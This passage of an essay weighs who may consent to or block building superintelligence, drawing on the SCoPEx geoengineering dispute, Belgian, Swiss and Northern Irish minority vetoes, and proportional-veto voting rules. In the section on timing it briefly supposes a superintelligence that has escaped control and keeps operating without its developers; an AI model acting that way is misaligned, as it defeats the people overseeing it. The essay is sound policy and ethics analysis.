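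Medicine often lets dying patients gamble on experimental drugs because the danger falls on them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom likens building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will eventually die without it. He argues that, for people alive today, even quite a high risk of catastrophe may be worth taking. But a surgeon operates only on patients who agree, while building superintelligence would also endanger everyone who had refused.

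A consent right would do nothing for the woman with motor neurone disease, because her agreement would have no effect if the church refused. A government can respect everyone's right to refuse a project by not building it, but it couldn't respect everyone's right to insist on one, because one person could demand a public laboratory and another a private company. This practical problem makes a right to insist unworkable, but it doesn't explain why the woman should die so that others can avoid a risk.

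One possible explanation is that doing harm is worse than withholding a benefit. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the philosopher Philippa Foot imagines five hospital patients whom doctors could save by making a gas. Making it would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom the doctors cannot move. Foot thinks they must not make the gas, because the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. If the doctors could move the sixth patient, the decision would be divisible and they could save everyone.

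On this view, developers who built superintelligence might kill members of the church, whereas a country that did not build it would only be failing to help the woman. But a ban also stops developers who are willing to help her. If a bystander holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns, most people would say the bystander did something much worse than not swimming out himself.

If the lifeguard could reach the water only by driving a truck through a crowd, a bystander would be right to take his keys. An ambulance on its way to a patient also endangers people in the street, but its driver doesn't need their consent, because the danger is small and the patient may die. The difference between harming people and withholding a benefit from them therefore gives people a strong claim to refuse a serious risk, but a weaker one as the risk gets smaller.

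It also does less for people who refuse for other reasons. Someone might accept that superintelligence was safe but oppose it because she valued human work. Building it would be a real loss to her, but letting her refusal stop the cure would be very hard to justify to a dying woman.

Patients could try to claim their own consent right over a ban. But if they could block a ban and the church could block any law permitting superintelligence, the existing rules would stay in force, and companies in the United States would keep building.

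### The balloon test near Kiruna

Solar geoengineering is the closest real precedent. It means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spreading fine particles in the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Winds would carry the particles around the world, so no country could do this without affecting others.

Harvard researchers proposed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) in 2014 to observe how particles mix and spread. According to SRM360's *SCoPEx*, they wanted data to improve computer simulations and planned to release very small quantities of particles, starting at 100 grams. The first balloon flight was due in June 2021 from the Esrange Space Center near Kiruna, in the Swedish part of Sápmi, the Sami homeland. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory behind the experiment, said this flight would test only the balloon's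 steering, power and communications, and would not carry the equipment to release particles.

The researchers had not consulted the Sami. The Saami Council represents Sami organisations in Sweden, Norway, Finland and Russia. *Dimming the midnight sun* (2023), a study of the dispute, found that the council heard about the flight from another Indigenous organisation, which campaigns against geoengineering.

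On 24 February 2021 the council and three Swedish environmental groups sent an open letter to the committee that advised Harvard on the project. *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (2021) asked the committee and the Swedish Space Corporation to cancel the flight. The signatories objected that the project had held no dialogue with the Sami, the Swedish government or Swedish civil society, and that the committee had no Swedish members. The Harvard team had argued that no single research project should have to settle whether geoengineering is ethical or who should decide on it. The signatories wanted those questions answered before the project went ahead, and wrote that the technology must not advance "in the absence of full, global consensus on its acceptability".

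The Swedish Space Corporation and Harvard called off the flight at the end of March. The advisory committee recommended suspending test flights in Sweden until it had consulted the public there, including Indigenous people, and the researchers agreed. The Harvard Crimson reported that one of them, David Keith, was considering moving the test to the United States.

On 4 June the council published a second letter, *Indigenous Peoples call on Harvard to shut down the SCoPEx project* (2021), asking Harvard to end the whole project. More than 30 Indigenous organisations from around the world signed it. The researchers told the committee in late 2023 that they intended to suspend SCoPEx, according to the committee's closing statement, which Lockley (2024) forwarded to a mailing list as *Final Report from the SCoPEx Advisory Committee*. On 18 March 2024 Harvard announced that Frank Keutsch, who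 led the experiment, was no longer pursuing it. Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, attributes the lack of any field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous people.

### An objection for the Sami and an objection for the world

The Sami objected partly because the researchers had planned to use their homeland without asking them. Harvard could have met this objection separately from their others, by asking the Sami and accepting a refusal, or by flying somewhere else with the agreement of the people there. In Australia, researchers tested a way of brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef with the consent of the local Indigenous organisation, the Manduburra, who sent an observer.

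It is less clear that the flight needed Sami consent under existing standards. James Anaya's strong presumption in favour of consent applies to measures with a significant, direct impact on a people's life or territory, but the Saami Council's *Petition* against the project accepts that even the later release of particles might have little or no effect on the surroundings. The Sami had a much better claim that Harvard and the Swedish authorities should have consulted them.

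The council's other objections concerned the whole world. It warned that full-scale use could disrupt the monsoons and endanger food and water for two billion people in Africa and Asia. If somebody started cooling the planet and then suddenly stopped, temperatures could rise very quickly. The council also feared that governments would use geoengineering as an excuse not to cut emissions. Anyone can make these arguments, and the Swedish environmental groups made several of them in the same letter. Being an Indigenous people gave the Sami no extra authority to decide for the rest of the world.

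The council's beliefs about nature fall between the two. It said that solar geoengineering makes humans the masters of nature, which contradicts what Sami people learn about living as part of it. This objection comes from Sami culture, but moving the balloon to Arizona would not satisfy it. The June letter refused approval for the technology "in or above our lands, territories and skies" and also "in any ecosystems anywhere". Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) supports the refusal over Sami land but not a worldwide ban based on one people's beliefs, for the same reason that a church could not ban superintelligence as a sin.

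Some of the people the council spoke for may also want the technology. The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte (2018), in *Indigeneity in Geoengineering Discourses*, quotes an argument by Keith and Joshua Horton that stopping research would leave poor countries to suffer from warming that rich countries caused. Those countries would be in much the same position as the woman with motor neurone disease. Whyte also cites interviews in the Solomon Islands, Alaska and Kenya in which Indigenous people differed on whether they supported geoengineering. SilverLining's *Sharing Sami Experiences* reports a later discussion with Sami speakers, where one agreed priority was to uphold FPIC in research on climate intervention. This does not rule out research that the people concerned accept.

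SCoPEx shows that a small people can help to stop a project, but their refusal did not bind everyone. The council had no legal power to forbid the flight, but it persuaded a state-owned company and a university, both of which cared about their reputations. Others could still experiment. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide over Mexico without asking the public. Mexico announced a ban, and the company moved its launches to Nevada. AI developers would be harder to persuade than Harvard was because they have far more money at stake, and they could also move.

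### Consent when nobody can opt out

Philosophers who write about geoengineering have proposed several definitions of consent to something that affects everyone. In *Toward Ethical Norms and Institutions for Climate Engineering Research* (2009), David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer drew on the ethics of medical experiments to argue that scientists should get the global public's consent, given through its governments, before doing any research outside computer models.

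Letting governments consent for their people would avoid asking eight billion people one by one, but governments would then speak for peoples they have often ignored. Sweden, Norway, Finland or Russia, for example, would decide for a Sami woman, depending on where she lives. If every government had to agree, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, could stop the research. If a majority were enough, the research could go ahead without the consent of the outvoted countries.

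Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer later changed their minds. In *Political legitimacy in decisions about experiments in solar radiation management* (2013), they conclude that universal consent is impractical and that global trials need only a politically legitimate decision. They looked at existing global institutions for possible models. Their conclusion applies fairly well to superintelligence, because a legitimate body could decide without giving every group a veto. But no such body exists for AI, and a legitimate decision could still impose a grave risk on people who opposed it.

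The timing of their 2009 proposal may be more useful than its method. The public could in principle allow a balloon to release 100 grams of particles and still refuse a fleet of aircraft to cool the planet. With superintelligence, the training run might itself produce the dangerous system. Geoengineers would also have to keep replacing the particles, which fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, whereas a superintelligence that had escaped control might keep operating without its developers' help. AI developers would therefore have to get consent earlier than geoengineers would for it to have any effect.

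Pak-Hang Wong's *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016) compares three kinds of consent. Explicit consent is a direct yes from each person. He thinks it is practically impossible to get for geoengineering, because some of the people affected are not yet born, scientists cannot fully inform anyone about effects they do not understand, and consent is hardly voluntary if nobody can opt out. These reasons also apply to superintelligence.

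Implied consent is based on what people have accepted in similar situations. The argument is that people who already live with one technology would accept another that is about as risky. Wong objects that this comparison needs an objective measure of risk, which is hard to find when the probabilities are unknown, and that it would let experts infer the public's answer without asking. The comparison is even harder to make for superintelligence, because nobody has lived with anything similar.

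Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under fair conditions. It is the easiest kind to get because nobody has to ask anyone, but it is unclear why an agreement that people never made should bind them. Wong adds that geoengineering raises questions about the good life on which reasonable people disagree, so there may be no answer that everyone would give. Superintelligence raises even more of these questions because it could change work, government and family life.

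Wong leaves open whether geoengineering is legitimate. He thinks critics are too quick to infer that people cannot consent at all because they cannot decide directly. Believers in participatory democracy will expect explicit consent, but those who trust representative institutions may accept a decision by elected politicians. A supporter of superintelligence could use this argument to defend a parliament's vote to build it, but would first have to defend letting a parliament make decisions that endanger people in other countries, who did not elect it.

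Whyte doubts that most Indigenous peoples can give meaningful consent or dissent to geoengineering under present conditions. They are not members of the United Nations, and many states do not recognise them. Even in the United States, which recognised 573 tribes when he was writing, some members feel that their tribal governments do not represent them, because federal officials imposed those forms of government to help extractive industries. Tribes also have fewer staff and less money than the agencies that consult them. Whyte expected that Indigenous peoples would probably not be among the groups that could oppose geoengineering with political force. Three years later the Saami Council did oppose it successfully, but it had help from large environmental groups and was trying to stop only one balloon.

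His other argument is that Indigenous peoples never agreed to the conditions in which others now ask for their consent. Colonisers took land on which companies later extracted fossil fuels, and the loss of that land left many peoples more exposed to a changing climate. For generations, they have asked for the return of land and respect for treaties. Asking them only whether they accept geoengineering leaves out those remedies. Whyte adds that a people that goes along with one project has not endorsed geoengineering in general. Similarly, the Woodland Cree's plan for a data centre in Alberta does not show that they want superintelligence, and developers should not treat it as approval.

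The same concern applies to other people with few choices. Whyte quotes the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who thinks that making others so desperate that they have to choose between terrible options is a special kind of wrong. A poor country might support superintelligence because it has too few doctors and hopes that machines could do their work. Its government might sincerely want to take the risk, but rich countries could pay to train more doctors now. If they refused, they would have little right to cite that government's agreement as a reason to build.

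## Ways to give a minority blocking power

Constitutions contain several mechanisms that fall between simple majority rule and unanimity. Each gives some minority *blocking power*. This is the extent to which a group of a given size can rule out options regardless of what everyone else wants. The mechanisms differ in who has this power, how many people must use it together, and what happens after they use it.

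### Supermajorities

Voters can block a measure under a two-thirds rule without sharing an identity or even the same reasons, so nobody has to decide which groups deserve protection. But a group with less than a third of the vote can't block a measure alone. The 30 per cent of American adults who said that nobody should ever build superhuman AI would fall just short, and the church with 20,000 members would hardly affect the result. A government could require 80 or 90 per cent approval instead, but agreement becomes harder to reach as the threshold rises, as Buchanan and Tullock described.

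A minority that controls a blocking third of the votes can also trade its support for a more lasting protection. Belgium needs a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament to amend its constitution, and its Dutch speakers, the Flemings, outnumber its French speakers. In 1970 the Flemings wanted the constitution to recognise a Flemish Community. According to *Introduction : le contexte institutionnel des difficultés actuelles*, French-speaking members supplied the missing votes in exchange for a special procedure for laws on the most sensitive subjects.

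Constitute's *Belgium 1831 (rev. 2025)* (2025) requires a special law for any change to the borders between language regions, among other things. A special law needs a majority in each language group as well as two-thirds of all the votes. After the 2010 election, the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2010) counted 88 members in its Dutch-speaking group and 62 in its French-speaking group. If everyone voted, 31 French speakers could stop a special law, because the other 31 would not be a majority of their group. Those 31, about a fifth of the chamber, would have a true veto, but only because they belong to a group that the constitution names.

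### Switzerland's double majority

An amendment to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of the vote both nationwide and in most of the country's 26 cantons, or states. Six cantons have half a vote each, so an amendment needs 12 of the 23 cantonal votes. The rule dates from 1848, the year after a group of mostly rural Catholic cantons lost a short civil war. It assured them that the more populous Protestant cantons could not rewrite the constitution alone.

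In November 2020, 50.7 per cent of voters supported an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage abroad. It failed because it won only 8.5 cantonal votes. A milder law that parliament had prepared as an alternative came into force.

In theory, about 9 per cent of Swiss voters could defeat an amendment if they made up just over half the voters in the smallest cantons. Opponents who made up 45 per cent of every canton, however, would lose in all 26. The rule protects minorities who live close together, but people who refuse superintelligence may be scattered.

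A double majority, which requires approval from most people and from most countries, would be more useful for a worldwide decision. Neither a few very populous countries nor many tiny ones could then authorise superintelligence alone. The poor country in the earlier example would gain some influence, but it would still need many allies to block approval.

### Belgium's alarm bell

Ordinary Belgian laws need only a simple majority, so the Flemings could pass them without any French-speaking votes. The "alarm bell" in Article 54 of the constitution gives each language group some protection. Three-quarters of a group's members can sign a motion stating that a bill would gravely damage relations between the communities. They must sign before the final vote, can use the motion only once per bill, and cannot use it against budgets or special laws. With 62 French-speaking members, the motion would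 need 47 signatures, a little under a third of the chamber.

Parliament then suspends the bill, and the cabinet has 30 days to give its opinion and suggest amendments. After that the chamber may vote, and a simple majority can still pass the bill, so the motion is not a veto. It has force because French and Dutch speakers have equal numbers in the cabinet, a guarantee that *Report on Electoral Rules and Affirmative Action for National Minorities* lists alongside the alarm bell. If the ministers cannot agree, the government may resign and the country may have to hold early elections (Cornet, 2008). The main purpose of the alarm bell is to deter the majority from drafting such bills.

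French speakers were reluctant to use it in their longest recent dispute with the Flemings, over the electoral district of Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde. The district combined bilingual Brussels with Dutch-speaking suburbs, so French speakers in the suburbs could vote for parties in the capital. On 7 November 2007, Flemish members of a parliamentary committee voted to split it. To avoid bringing down the government, the French speakers chose a slower procedure, in which three-quarters of the members of one Belgian assembly can make another suspend a bill while the two negotiate. Each round lasted 120 days. The first expired in May 2008, and a second French-speaking assembly started another the next day.

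The French speakers finally sounded the alarm bell on 29 April 2010, according to Wasaweb's *Belgium Alarm bell sounded* (2010). The government had already resigned over the dispute. After the election that June, politicians took 541 days to form a new government. Parliament split the district in 2012, as part of a wider agreement that let French speakers in six of the suburbs keep voting in Brussels.

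The minority did not prevent the change, but it delayed it by almost five years and won a concession. A delay followed by a second vote would also suit a decision on superintelligence better than a permanent veto. But thirty days would be far too short, and a government determined to build might wait until they had passed. Belgian ministers had to negotiate because neither language group could govern without the other. That would not be true of the church or the translators.

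Belgium has a similar procedure for minorities defined by their beliefs, which could include the church. A 1971 law lets members of a Community's parliament ask the federal parliament to examine a bill they think discriminates on ideological or philosophical grounds. The Belgian Senate (2020) considered one of these motions, against a Flemish bill on subsidies for adult social and cultural organisations. Because the law concerns discrimination, the church could use a procedure like this to defend its schools, but probably not to stop other people from building superintelligence.

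### Northern Ireland's petition of concern

The 1998 Good Friday Agreement, which largely ended three decades of violence in Northern Ireland, set up an Assembly in which unionists and nationalists share power. Unionists want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists want it to join the Republic of Ireland. To prevent either side from using a majority against the other, the agreement let any 30 members sign a *petition of concern* against a measure. The measure then needed cross-community support, meaning either a majority overall and within each group, or 60 per cent overall and at least 40 per cent within each group.

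Members used the petition 115 times between 2011 and 2016, according to The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*. They blocked fewer decisions than that, because they often tabled separate petitions against several clauses of the same bill, as *Petitions of Concern* points out. They still used it on 31 different bills and motions. These included welfare reform and three attempts to reprimand politicians, neither of which obviously threatened one community.

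The best-known case was same-sex marriage. In November 2015 the Assembly voted for it by 53 to 52, but the motion failed because the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had signed a petition and most unionists voted no. The DUP then held 38 of the 108 seats, enough to sign a petition alone. In Hansard's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021), Professor Jonathan Tonge says that the petition "clearly was used as a veto" in these years, often by the DUP alone. Gay people were also a minority, but not one of the two that the agreement was meant to protect, and a device for protecting minorities was used against them. The UK Parliament ended the deadlock in 2019 by legalising same-sex marriage itself.

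Under the agreement, a petition was meant to work more like an inquiry, with a special committee checking whether the disputed measure respected equality and human rights. Another witness in Hansard (2021) told MPs that no petition had ever led to such a committee. The *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Act 2022* (2022) tightened the rules. The 30 signatories must now come from more than one party, and 30 members must confirm the petition after 14 days. Members can no longer use a petition to protect a politician from punishment or to stop a bill at the vote on its general principles. But in January 2026 the Assembly had still not introduced the standing orders that the reform requires, according to a statement by the leader of the opposition, the SDLP's *O'Toole* (2026).

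### Rights that courts enforce

A constitutional right can protect a minority of one. In 1940 the US Supreme Court let a Pennsylvania school district expel two children who were Jehovah's Witnesses and refused to salute the flag. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the court reversed itself and held that no school could force a child to salute. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that fundamental rights "may not be submitted to vote". The Witnesses needed no signatures or allies in the legislature, but they did need to persuade a majority of nine judges. The court had reached opposite results under the same constitution.

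Judges usually protect people from what a government does to them in particular, but they have sometimes ruled on policies that affect everyone. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights agreed with an association of older Swiss women that their government had not done enough to protect them from climate change, although 51.6 per cent of Swiss voters had rejected a stricter climate law in 2021. The judges left the choice of measures to Switzerland, and both houses of its parliament declared that the country was already doing enough.

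In a similar lawsuit over superintelligence, a court could order a government to reduce the danger. The order would not give the person who sued a right to refuse a safe machine. She would also need to sue in a court with authority over the country where the developers worked, which would be difficult if she lived in Kenya and they lived in California.

Courts can also restrain the use of blocking powers. Ministers in Northern Ireland's regional government, the Executive, have their own procedure for demanding a cross-community vote there, called the St Andrews veto. Ministers used it to stop Irish language and Ulster Scots strategies that the law required the Executive to adopt. The High Court then found that the Executive had acted unlawfully, according to *Written evidence NI Ministers Elections and PoC Bill June 21* (2021) by CAJ, a Belfast human rights organisation.

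| Device | Who can block | What it takes | How deadlock ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds majority | Anyone | More than a third of the votes | The existing rules stay |
| Swiss double majority | Voters in enough cantons | Defeat in cantons with 11.5 of the 23 votes | The amendment fails, and parliament may pass a milder law |
| Belgian special law | Either language group | Half the votes cast in the group | The existing law stays until the groups agree |
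| Belgian alarm bell | Either language group | Three-quarters of the group's members | The chamber votes after 30 days, or the government falls |
| Petition of concern | Unionists or nationalists | 30 of 90 members, from more than one party, then enough votes against in one community | The measure fails |
| Constitutional right | Anyone whose right a law violates | A favourable judgment | The government obeys, or the majority changes the constitution |

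### Calhoun and Lijphart on mutual vetoes

Calhoun wanted each major interest in the country to be able to block national decisions. He called agreement among all of them the *concurrent majority*, in contrast to the numerical majority, which counts individuals as if the whole country had one interest. In *A Disquisition on Government*, he expected vetoes to produce compromise, because every interest needs some government and none could get it without the others' agreement. He compared this to a jury, whose twelve members usually reach a unanimous verdict because they cannot go home until they do.

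Calhoun also cited Poland, where for much of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries a single member of parliament could defeat a bill and end the session. He admired how long the system had lasted. But members used their veto more and more, sometimes because foreign powers had bribed them. The state could barely legislate, and it was too weak to resist when its neighbours divided it up.

The greater fault in Calhoun's theory is which interests he chose to protect. In 1850 enslaved people made up about 58 per cent of South Carolina's population. A veto for the state would have protected its white citizens, who were a minority in the country but dominated the enslaved majority at home. Calhoun gave the veto to those who already ruled the state, unlike Indigenous consent, which belongs to a whole people.

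The political scientist Arend Lijphart gave the idea a more defensible form. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), he studied countries with deep religious or linguistic divisions, including Belgium and Switzerland, and found that they could remain stable if their leaders shared power. This system had four elements: a *mutual veto*, a coalition government of all the main groups, a proportional share of seats and public jobs for each group, and self-government for each group in its own affairs.

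Lijphart admitted that a mutual veto is a kind of minority rule, but he thought groups would seldom abuse it. A group that blocked everything could expect the others to retaliate, and all of them would see that constant deadlock hurt everyone. He also thought that having the veto would make each group feel safer and so less inclined to use it. Belgium's French speakers behaved much as he predicted when they put off using the alarm bell for more than two years. The DUP did not behave this way, perhaps because it lost little when marriage law stayed as it was.

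These reasons for restraint would be weak in a decision about superintelligence. If a ban is already in place, a group that wants superintelligence never built does not need the others' cooperation, because deadlock keeps the ban. The group would also have little reason to fear retaliation if it cared about this decision more than about everything else the government did. Lijphart's argument works best when groups bargain over many issues for many years, whereas people might be able to make the decision to build superintelligence only once.

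### Blocking power in proportion to numbers

Belgium and Northern Ireland had to name the groups they wanted to protect. Dong and colleagues try to avoid this in their model of collective consent. Each voter ranks the options and marks the ones she accepts, and a formula determines from the ballots which groups can block which options. A group can be any set of voters who object to the same thing.

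The idea comes from *The Proportional Veto Principle* (1981), in which the French economist Hervé Moulin proposed that a group with a tenth of the voters should be able to exclude a tenth of the options. He showed that a rule cannot guarantee every group more than its proportional share without sometimes leaving no options. For example, if ten equal groups could each exclude two of ten options, together they might exclude all ten.

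Moulin used only rankings. Dong and colleagues add acceptance, so that nobody can help to block an option she accepts. Under their *Disapproval Veto Core*, a group of *s* voters out of *n* blocks an option if two conditions hold:

- No member of the group accepts the option.
- The share of all options that every member ranks above it is greater than 1 − *s*/*n*.

Suppose 35 of 100 voters rank ten options identically and accept none of them. They can block an option if they all prefer more than 65 per cent of the list to it, so they can block the options they rank eighth, ninth and tenth. In general, a group of *s* out of *n* voters can guarantee the exclusion of a share of the options up to *s*/*n*.

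One way to picture the Disapproval Veto Core is to give every voter an equal budget for excluding options. If there are five options, excluding each one takes slightly more than a fifth of everyone's budgets combined. A group can pool its budgets to exclude an option, but all the voters together can't exclude all five. The rule therefore always approves at least one option, even if every voter rejects every option.

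The *Approval-Weighted Veto Core* prevents this by comparing the group's size with the number of voters who accept the option. If *a* voters accept it, the second condition becomes that every member must rank more than a 1 − *s*/*a* share of the options above it, and these must be the same options for every member. A group can therefore block an option more easily when fewer voters accept it, and an option that nobody accepts fails automatically.

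A group is weakest when everyone outside it accepts the option, because *a* is then as large as it can be, at *n* − *s*. Even in this case the group can guarantee the exclusion of a share of up to *s*/(*n* − *s*), as long as it contains no more than half the voters. With 100 voters, the guarantees are:

| Size of group | Disapproval Veto Core, *s*/*n* | Approval-Weighted Veto Core, *s*/(*n* − *s*) |
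|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 11% |
| 25 | 25% | 33% |
| 40 | 40% | 67% |
| 50 | 50% | 100% |

Small groups therefore have about the same power under both rules, while large minorities have much more under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core. An option needs the acceptance of at least half the voters to pass, because if more than half reject it, *s*/*a* is greater than 1 and it fails wherever they rank it.

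Doubling everyone's budget under the Disapproval Veto Core would have the same effect, but would also double the power of every tiny group. It could also let an extra voter who rejected a blocked option cause it to pass, because adding her would shrink the blocking group's share of the electorate. This cannot happen under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, because she would not add to the number who accept the option.

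### Build or do not build

Suppose voters choose between building superintelligence and not building it. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, a group of *s* out of *n* voters can block an option only if the share of options they prefer to it is greater than 1 − *s*/*n*. Those who refuse to build prefer one of the two options to building, a share of one half, so they need more than half the voters to block it and are no better off than under majority rule.

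The Approval-Weighted Veto Core helps the minority more. If everyone else accepts building, a minority of *s* out of *n* voters can block it when *s*/(*n* − *s*) is greater than one half, so it needs more than a third of the voters, the same as under a two-thirds rule.

Suppose 60 of 100 voters accept only building and 40 accept only not building. The 40 can block building, because 40/60 is about 0.67, which is above 0.5. But the 60 can also block not building, because 60/40 is 1.5. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core therefore approves neither option, whereas the Disapproval Veto Core would approve building.

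Having no approved option makes sense when voters are judging a chatbot's answers, since somebody can write a better one. But a country must either build superintelligence or not, so if voters approve neither, the existing law would presumably stay in force, whether or not it banned building. The model therefore needs a default, and a government that treated building as requiring consent would have made not building the default before anyone voted.

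### Who writes the list

A minority has more blocking power when the list contains more alternatives to the option it fears. Suppose there are five options and a group rejects the one it ranks last. The group prefers the other four, or four-fifths of the list, to that option. It can block the option under the Disapproval Veto Core if it makes up more than a fifth of the voters. Under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, it needs more than a sixth if everyone else accepts the option.

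Whether this helps people who refuse superintelligence depends on what the five options are. If the list has one plan to build it and four alternatives (a five-year ban, a ten-year ban, a permanent ban, and a ban with an exception for medical research), the refusers rank the building plan last and can block it with little more than a sixth or a fifth of the vote. If the list has four plans to build it and one option not to, the refusers must block all four plans to stop superintelligence. That includes the plan they dislike least, and they prefer only one of the five options to that one.

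| Options on the list | Share needed to block all building under the Disapproval Veto Core | Share needed under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, if everyone else accepts every building plan |
|---|---|---|
| One building plan, one alternative | More than 1/2 | More than 1/3 |
| One building plan, four alternatives | More than 1/5 | More than 1/6 |
| Four building plans, one alternative | More than 4/5 | More than 4/9 |

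Under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, a minority of 40 per cent could stop superintelligence if there were only one plan to build it, but not if there were four, even if the four were almost the same. A government that wanted to build could list laboratories in four different cities, and if the minority disliked all four plans equally, it could not block any of them. Opponents could use the same tactic against building by listing bans of five, six, seven and eight years.

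Extra options can be a trick, but they can also help a minority. Suppose 30 per cent of voters refuse superintelligence, and the four building plans differ in how much testing they require. If everyone else accepts all four, the 30 per cent can use the Approval-Weighted Veto Core to block the two with the least testing. They cannot stop superintelligence, but they can force the majority to choose a safer plan. A minority that feared disaster would gain something from this compromise, but members of the church who thought all four plans equally sinful would not.

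Whoever writes the list of plans therefore controls how much protection a minority gets. A citizens' assembly might write a fairer list than the developers or the government would, and a rule could combine plans that differed only trivially. But somebody would have to decide which differences were trivial. A supporter might count plans for laboratories in four different countries as one plan, while a voter who feared only one of those countries would not.

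### Testing the rules on real and simulated votes

Dong and colleagues tested their rules on five sets of data. In one, people ranked four AI-generated answers to an ethical question and could mark any as unacceptable. Nine more cases came from surveys of voters in real elections. The researchers built 60 cases from the priorities that 301 people gave for allocating donated kidneys, and another 60 from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people around the world whom a driverless car should save. They also simulated 600 elections.

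They compared these rules with a simple majority threshold, which approves every option that at least half the voters accept. An option failed their test of minority protection if some group could have blocked it under the Disapproval Veto Core.

| Data | Cases | Cases where the majority threshold passed an option that failed the minority test | Cases where the Disapproval Veto Core passed an option that fewer than half accepted |
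|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers to ethical prompts | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Kidney allocation | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Real elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated elections | 600 | 115 | 347 |

The majority threshold failed to protect a minority in 16 per cent of the cases on AI answers and 62 per cent of those on kidneys. The Disapproval Veto Core has the opposite weakness of passing options that few voters accept. In the real elections, typically only 4 per cent of voters accepted the least popular option it passed. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core never failed either test, but a proof had already shown that it couldn't, so the experiments are more useful for showing how often a majority threshold fails than for showing that the new rule works.

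The AI answers are the best evidence of this, because people ranked them and said which they found unacceptable. The 16 per cent failure rate covers only prompts where somebody rejected at least one answer, so the rate across all prompts would be lower. The kidney and driverless-car results rely on calculations of what voters would accept, based on their stated or estimated priorities. In the Moral Machine data, each "voter" was a whole country, which hides any minorities inside it. None of the cases involved a decision as grave or as hard to reverse as building superintelligence, and people might use a veto differently if they thought their lives were at stake.

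### Lies, stakes and history

The model assumes that voters tell the truth. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 30 refuse superintelligence, 10 would prefer not to build it but could accept it, and 60 want it. If everyone answers honestly, 70 accept building it, and the 30 cannot block it under the Approval-Weighted Veto Core because 30/70 is less than one half. If the 10 falsely say that they reject it, the ratio becomes 40/60, which is enough to block it. Nobody can check whether a voter finds something unacceptable, so people with mild objections would have good reason to exaggerate.

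Rankings also don't show how much people would lose. A translator who expects to change careers and a mother who expects her child to die may both rank building superintelligence last and mark it unacceptable, and the formulas give them equal weight. This avoids an argument about whose suffering is worse, but it leaves out the unequal stakes that weaken the case for majority rule. People in other countries have no effect on the result unless they are included among the voters.

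Both rules also ignore who the voters are. If both groups could vote, a group of slaveholders would have had the same power as an equally large group of people they had enslaved. Young wanted to give oppressed groups a veto, but ballots don't show which groups are oppressed. They also don't show that a people governed its land before the state existed, or that the state took that land.

In the dam case, the valley's people are only one in 2,500 of the country's voters. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, they could be sure of blocking even their last-ranked option only if the list had more than 2,500 options. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core would barely improve their position. To respect their consent, the country would have to ask them before drawing up the list, and leave out any plan to flood the valley if they refused.
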